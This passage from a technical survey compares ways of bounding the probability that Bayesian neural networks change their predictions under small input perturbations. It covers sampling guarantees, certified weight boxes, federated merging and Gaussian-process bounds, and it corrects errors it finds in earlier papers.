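These attacks measure how often the averaged prediction is correct, so they provide little direct information about p. However, a strong enough attack on the average gives a lower bound on p. With C classes, a network that predicts A gives it a probability of at least 1/C. If an attack lowers the averaged probability of A to b at some input in T, at most a share C × b of the networks can still predict A there. Suppose there are ten classes, 95% of the networks predict A at x*, and the attack lowers the averaged probability of A to 0.01. Then at most 10% of the networks still predict A, so at least 85% have changed their prediction and p is at least 0.85. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to calculate this bound because they do not include b.

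The 2019 attack results concern individual networks, with the random class of Problem 2. Feng and colleagues did not review them, so it is unknown whether the same coding errors affected them. Attacking one drawn network at a time avoids the mistake of averaging gradients, but a doubled softmax or scores that round to 1 could still make the attack miss changes, which would make the estimates too low. A simple check is to increase the radius until the attack succeeds on nearly every network. If it still fails at a radius large enough to turn any image into any other, the attack is faulty.

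### Building resistance into the posterior

Some newer work assumes that networks must be trained to resist attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses an undefended variational network as the baseline and compares its proposed defences with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Its tests include a version of Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack on both accuracy and uncertainty.

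*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) changes the posterior by replacing the usual loss on each training example with the loss under an adversarial change to the input, so that weights which fail under small changes become less plausible. In the experiments, this posterior was consistently more robust than the standard one. The models were linear, with no hidden layers, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

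Counting networks drawn from such a posterior estimates p for the altered distribution. Feng and colleagues object that several earlier methods of this kind for neural networks no longer approximate the posterior of the original model. A low p for one of these methods is evidence that the defence works, but it does not show whether Bayesian inference on the original model would also have given a low p.

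## Bounds on the same probability without sampling error

A count of drawn networks can be misleading because the draws may be unrepresentative. More draws reduce the failure probability γ, but never to zero. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues published a method that avoids this risk. It finds regions of weights in which every network is provably safe and adds up their posterior probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the safety probability, which is the probability that a drawn network's outputs stay in the acceptable set S on all of T.

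### Boxes of safe weights

The method works best when q is Gaussian with independent weights, as in the usual form of variational inference. Each region is a box, with its own range for each weight.

1. Draw a weight vector from q as the centre of the box.
2. Let every weight vary in both directions by a chosen multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Compute a range that contains the network's output for all inputs in T and all weights in the box at once.
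4. Keep the box if the whole range lies in S, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat with new centres, and make sure that the boxes kept do not overlap.
6. Compute the probability of each box under q, called its mass, and add up the masses.

The printed algorithm multiplies by the variance in the second step, while the accompanying code uses the standard deviation. For a standard deviation of 0.00001, the printed version would make the boxes 100,000 times narrower than the code does.

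The third step extends interval propagation from networks with fixed weights to networks whose weights also have ranges. The smallest and largest products of an input and its weight each occur at one of the four combinations of end points, so the method computes all four. Linear bounds can also handle weight ranges. In the 2020 experiments, they gave slightly higher certified probabilities than interval propagation but took about five times as long.

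The mass of a box is a product over the weights:

P(box) = ∏ [ Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j) ]

Here l_j and u_j are the ends of the range for weight j, μ_j and σ_j are its mean and standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) illustrates the idea using a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both standard Gaussian. Its output is max(0, w₂ · max(0, w₁x)), and an output of at most 1 is safe. Let T be the interval from 0.8 to 1, and let every box extend by 1 on each side of its centre.

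| Centre (w₁, w₂) | Output range on T | Result | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 to 1 | kept | 0.466 |
| (−2, 0) | 0 | kept | 0.107 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | kept | 0.107 |
| (2, 0) | 0 to 3 | discarded | – |

For the first box, w₁ runs from −1 to 1, and multiplying its endpoints by those of x gives −1, −0.8, 0.8 and 1. The hidden unit and the output therefore both lie between 0 and 1. Most networks in the last box are safe, but the box is excluded because a few are not. The three remaining boxes give a lower bound of 0.681 on the safety probability, whose true value is 0.948.

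The random centres affect only how much mass the method finds. An unlucky choice gives a low bound, never a false one.

When S requires one fixed class, p is at most 1 minus the safety probability, so the total mass also gives an upper bound on p.

### The upper bound

In 2023, Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound, which uses boxes of weights in which every network is unsafe. The method runs an adversarial attack on the network at the centre of a box to find an input in T with an unacceptable output. It then fixes that input and lets only the weights vary within the box. If the whole output range lies outside S, every network in the box fails at that input, which is enough to show that they are all unsafe. The safety probability is at most 1 minus the total mass of such boxes.

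In the two-weight example, one box contains all networks whose weights are both between 1.1 and 2.9. At x = 1, their outputs are between 1.21 and 8.41, so all these networks are unsafe. The box has a mass of 0.018, and the safety probability must lie between 0.681 and 0.982.

An unsafe box gives a lower bound on p only if one also proves that every network in the box predicts the reference class at x*. Otherwise, its networks may predict the same wrong class on all of T and so never change their prediction.

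Using more boxes brings the two bounds closer, but they may not meet. Bound propagation overestimates the output range, so some boxes remain undecided no matter how many centres one draws.

### Overlapping boxes and an error in the code

Boxes around random centres can overlap, so adding their masses counts the overlap twice. The 2023 paper corrects for this with the Bonferroni inequalities. The simplest version subtracts the mass of every pairwise overlap from the sum, which gives a lower bound. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so its mass is easy to compute. The formula printed in the paper has its signs reversed.

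Batten and colleagues found a more serious error in the code for the 2020 paper. For each weight, the code merged the ranges from all safe boxes and computed the probability of the merged range. It then multiplied these probabilities across the weights. This gives the probability of a much larger region, most of which the verifier may never have examined.

In the two-weight example, the boxes centred on (−2, 2), (0, 0) and (2, −2) are all safe and have a total mass of 0.516. Merging the ranges weight by weight gives −3 to 3 for both weights, with a mass of 0.995. This is not a valid lower bound because it exceeds the true value of 0.948. The merged region includes unsafe networks, such as the one with both weights equal to 2.

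The 2020 paper reported a bound within 5% of an estimate from 500 draws, for a network with two layers of 512 units. With the corrected code, Batten and colleagues obtained an average bound of 22% for that design. The algorithm is sound, but the 2020 values are too high.

### Why the bounds loosen with size

Each additional weight multiplies the probability in a box by a factor below 1. For one weight, a range of three standard deviations on each side of the mean holds 0.9973 of the probability. For 1,000 independent weights, a box built from these ranges holds 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.07. This is the most a box of that size can hold, and one centred on a typical random draw holds about 10⁻¹⁵. Adding boxes of the same size helps little because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights, as Batten and colleagues point out.

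Making the boxes wider recovers the mass surprisingly quickly. These are the half-widths at which a box centred on the mean holds 95% of the probability:

| Independent weights | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 |
| 100,000 | 5.02 |
| 4.3 million | 5.70 |

Proving that such a box is safe is harder. For a unit with 784 inputs, all equal to 1, whose weights have standard deviation σ, a random draw typically shifts the sum by about 28σ, because most of the individual shifts cancel out. But a box of five standard deviations also contains the network in which all 784 weights shift by 5σ in the same direction, which shifts the sum by 3,920σ. That network has practically no chance of being drawn, but the verifier must allow for it. The resulting shift is about 39 when σ is 0.01, which makes a proof hopeless, but only about 0.04 when σ is 0.00001.

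This is why most of the successful certificates are for extremely narrow posteriors. Batten and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.00001 for the six networks they took from the 2020 paper and about 0.001 for two more that they trained. A posterior with a standard deviation of 0.00001 behaves almost like a single network. For one of the six, 89.1% of correctly classified images had a certified probability above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

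The same arithmetic casts doubt on some of the results from 2023. For handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues used five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations on a network with about 102,000 weights. By their own formula, such a box holds at most about 10⁻⁵⁵² of the probability, yet they report informative bounds. For the collision-avoidance system, they used five boxes of the same width on networks with about 5,000 weights and found a safety probability above 0.98 in 74% of the cases. Each of those boxes can hold at most about 10⁻²⁷ of the probability. Either the description of the settings or the calculation must be wrong, so the percentages for variational posteriors need recomputing before anyone relies on them. The problem does not affect the HMC results, whose "boxes" are single stored networks.

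### Growing the boxes

Batten and colleagues replaced boxes of one fixed size with boxes that grow. Their first algorithm starts with a small box around each centre, widens it step by step until the verifier can no longer prove it safe, and keeps the last box that passed. With the same centres and starting size, the resulting bound is at least as high as the one from fixed boxes.

The second algorithm also uses the gradient of the correct class's lead with respect to each weight. If increasing a weight raises the lead, the box extends further upwards in that weight than downwards. If the weight has no local effect, as when it feeds a ReLU that is switched off, the box extends further in both directions. On one CIFAR-10 image, this raised the certified probability from 36.5% to 97.8%. The algorithm's first box is already larger than the fixed one, so it can fail where the fixed box passes,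 although Batten and colleagues state that this algorithm also never does worse than fixed boxes.

The comparison gave all three methods the same number of bound-propagation runs per image. It also tuned the size of the fixed boxes by a grid search. The table shows the average certified safety probability for some of the networks:

| Network | Radius ε | Fixed boxes | Growing | Growing with gradient |
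|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Digits, one layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, two layers of 150 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Digits, two layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, two layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

According to the paper's summary, the bounds are up to 40% tighter, but the largest gain in its results is 32.4 percentage points, for the first network in the table. The CIFAR-10 result has a radius of 0, so the image does not change. Only the last three layers of that network are Bayesian. The network classifies 72% of the images correctly, but uncertainty about the weights alone limits the certificate to half that level.

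A radius of 0.001 is also very small, about a quarter of one grey level, so T contains only one image that a computer could store with 256 levels.

### Networks merged from several parties

Hospitals or companies that cannot share their data may each train a Bayesian neural network and send only its posterior to a central server, which merges the networks by averaging their weights. Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026) extend weight boxes to this case in *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*. Certifying each party's network separately does not guarantee that the merged network is safe, since the average of two safe networks can be unsafe.

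The method takes one box from each party and averages the end points weight by weight. The resulting box contains exactly the networks that averaging can produce from those boxes. If the verifier finds this merged box safe, the method adds the product of the probability masses of the parties' boxes to its total. The masses can be multiplied because the parties draw their weights independently.

This product shrinks quickly as parties are added. If each party's boxes hold 80% of its posterior, combinations from two parties cover at most 64% and combinations from five at most 33%. There can also be too many combinations to search. With up to eight boxes per party, five parties can have 32,768 combinations, and the search checked at most 20,000 in the experiments.

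A more direct approach is to search for safe boxes in the distribution of the merged weights, which the server can compute because an average of independent Gaussian weights is also Gaussian. For small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average certified safety probability was between 22.51% and 46.89% when the method combined the parties' boxes, and between 72.05% and 91.39% when it searched the merged distribution directly. The second range also includes results from a merging rule that multiplies the posteriors instead of averaging the weights.

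Mohammadi and colleagues tested under favourable conditions. They set every standard deviation to 0.00001 after training, used a radius of 0.001, and tested only images the network classified correctly. They describe the experiment as a study of how to build certificates rather than of realistic posteriors.

### The Gaussian-process bound

A different approach works with the distribution of the outputs instead of the weights. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, bound the probability that a Gaussian process changes its output by more than δ somewhere in T. For a fall in a single output, the bound has the form

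P(fall of more than δ somewhere in T) ≤ exp( −(δ − m − μ)² / (2σ²) )

Here m is the largest fall in the mean output, σ is the largest standard deviation of the difference between the outputs at x* and x, and μ is the expected maximum over T of the random part of the fall. The formula holds only when δ > m + μ. It follows from the Borell-TIS inequality, under which the maximum of a Gaussian process rarely exceeds its expected value by many standard deviations.

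μ is hard to compute, so the proof in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* replaces it with an upper limit from Dudley's entropy integral, which depends on how many small regions are needed to cover T. The resulting bound on the probability is sensitive to this limit. With δ = 0.35, m = 0.05 and σ = 0.05, raising the limit on μ from 0.1 to 0.25 raises the bound from about 0.0003 to about 0.61.

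*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) replaces the mean of the maximum with its median, which usually gives a tighter bound. If the median were also 0.1, the first bound would fall from 0.0003 to 0.00003.

For a true Gaussian process, the bound holds with certainty. Cardelli and colleagues also applied it to a fully connected digit classifier, on the grounds that very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes. That step has no error bound, for three reasons:

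- The convergence theorem describes a limit. It does not state how far a network with, say, 512 units per layer is from that limit.
- Convergence concerns the outputs at finitely many inputs, whereas the bound concerns the maximum over all of T.
- The bound can be as small as 0.0003, and even a slight departure from a Gaussian distribution could make the true probability several times larger.

If the total variation distance between the network's outputs on T and those of the process were known, it could be added to the bound. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues noted that such guarantees apply to the approximation, not to the actual network.

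### The averaged prediction over all of T

For systems that average the outputs of their networks, a sampling guarantee at one input is not enough, because an adversary can choose the input after the networks are drawn. With 292 draws, the sampled average of a class probability is within 0.075 of the posterior average with probability at least 92.5%, but only at an input chosen before the draws.

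As an extreme example, suppose that an input is a string of a million binary digits, and that each network outputs the digit at one randomly chosen position. The posterior average is then the share of ones in the string. After 292 draws, the string with ones only at the drawn positions has a sampled average of 1 but a posterior average of at most 0.0003.

A covering argument can repair the guarantee if the outputs change slowly. Choose a grid of N points such that every input in T is within a distance r of one of them. If no network's output changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs, both averages change by at most Kr between an input and its nearest grid point. A union bound over the grid then limits the error on all of T to θ + 2Kr, with

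n = ln(2N/γ) / (2θ²)

For a digit image with 784 pixels, a maximum-norm radius of 0.1 and K = 10, keeping 2Kr at 0.02 requires r = 0.001. The grid then has 100 points per pixel, so N is 100 to the power of 784. With θ = γ = 0.075, the formula gives about 321,000 draws. Drawing that many networks is possible, but the guarantee only links the sampled average to the posterior average. Finding the lowest value of the sampled average on T still requires either evaluating all the grid points or verifying the 321,000 networks jointly. With four inputs instead of 784, the same calculation gives about 1,930 draws and 100 million grid points, which is feasible for a small network.

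Gaussian weights can also be arbitrarily large, so no finite constant K holds for every network. The argument then requires a proven bound on the average K under the posterior.

Sampling can avoid the grid if a verifier computes, for each drawn network, a lower limit on the probability of class A over all of T. The posterior mean of these limits is never above the lowest averaged probability of A in T. Each limit is between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, subtracting 0.075 from the mean of 231 sampled limits gives a valid lower bound with probability at least 92.5%. The bound is loose when different networks have their lowest values at different inputs. In the earlier example of scattered flips, it could not exceed 0.4, although the averaged probability never falls below 0.73.

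Weight boxes bound the average in a similar way but without γ. For each box, the method of Wicker and colleagues computes the lowest and highest probability of a class over all inputs in T and all weights in the box. The boxes do not have to be safe. If box i has mass P_i, and its lowest and highest values are a_i and b_i, then everywhere in T

Σ P_i a_i ≤ averaged probability ≤ Σ P_i b_i + (1 − Σ P_i)

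The last term allows for the networks outside all the boxes, which might give the class a probability of 1. Suppose the boxes hold 90% of the posterior, and the probability of A in them is always between 0.80 and 0.95. The averaged probability of A is then between 0.72 and 0.955, so the averaged prediction is A on all of T. If the boxes hold only 7%, the lower bound is at most 0.07 and the upper bound is at least 0.93, so the bounds don't determine the averaged prediction even if the boxes favour A.

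Adams and colleagues designed BNN-DP (2023) for this average. Wicker and colleagues describe it as a method that uses dynamic programming and propagates bounds through the values of the network's units instead of its weights. For fixed inputs to a layer with Gaussian weights, each unit's weighted sum is a single Gaussian variable, however many weights go into it, so the method doesn't have to cover a space with one dimension per weight. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that it is more precise than weight boxes, but it bounds only the averaged prediction, not the safety probability.

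### Choosing between sampling and weight boxes

| | Sampling | Weight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Within θ, except with probability γ | No sampling error |
| Posterior | Any that supplies independent draws | Independent Gaussian weights, in practice very narrow |
| Network size | Millions of weights, if a verifier can handle each network | 26% certified with about 670,000 weights, 0% with 1.9 million |
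| Cost for θ = 0.075 | 152 to 292 full checks | Often thousands of quick checks, with no guaranteed precision |
| Main source of looseness | θ and undecided networks | Mass outside the boxes and overestimated output ranges |

Both methods need a sound verifier, and neither accounts for the distance between q and the exact posterior. For HMC, Wicker and colleagues shrink each box to a single stored draw. The bounds then cover the whole stored set, but not the distribution the draws came from. They can also be loose, because bound propagation still overestimates each network's output range on T. In the collision-avoidance test, the lower and upper bounds on the averaged output of the HMC networks differed by 0.11 on average and 0.72 at most. For other posteriors without a simple formula, the 2020 paper suggests computing the mass by random sampling, which reintroduces sampling error.

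Checking a single box is fast. In 2020, checking 10,500 boxes with interval bounds took 136 seconds on a network with 512 hidden units, or about 0.013 seconds per box. Complete checks of hard networks take far longer.

Two studies allow a comparison on the same networks. Batten and colleagues checked 50 draws from each posterior with interval bounds and found that, for most networks, the share proven safe was still above the certified probability. Mohammadi and colleagues checked 300 draws per image in the same way, and the share proven safe was 5.47 to 13.25 percentage points above the certificate from boxes in the merged distribution. Sampling error is smaller than these gaps at such high values. If 285 of 300 draws are safe, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval starts at about 0.92, three points below the estimate. Sampling was therefore usually tighter, even on posteriors that suit the boxes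 well.

Avoiding γ is rarely a strong reason to use weight boxes, because γ shrinks quickly as draws are added. For θ = 0.075, the Okamoto bound requires 1,904 draws to bring γ down to one in a billion. At that level, a wrong result is far more likely to come from a fault in the verifier than from sampling error. Weight boxes make sense when the network is small, the posterior is narrow, and a standard or regulator requires a proof with no statistical component. A fixed set of stored networks needs neither method if a complete verifier can check them all.

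One can also combine sampling with safe boxes. If the boxes contain 80% of the posterior, all unsafe networks lie in the remaining 20%, so one draws networks from q and verifies only those outside the boxes. Verifying 292 such networks gives the fraction of networks outside the boxes that are unsafe to within 0.075, and the overall probability to within 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015. Plain sampling would need about 7,300 checks for the same precision.
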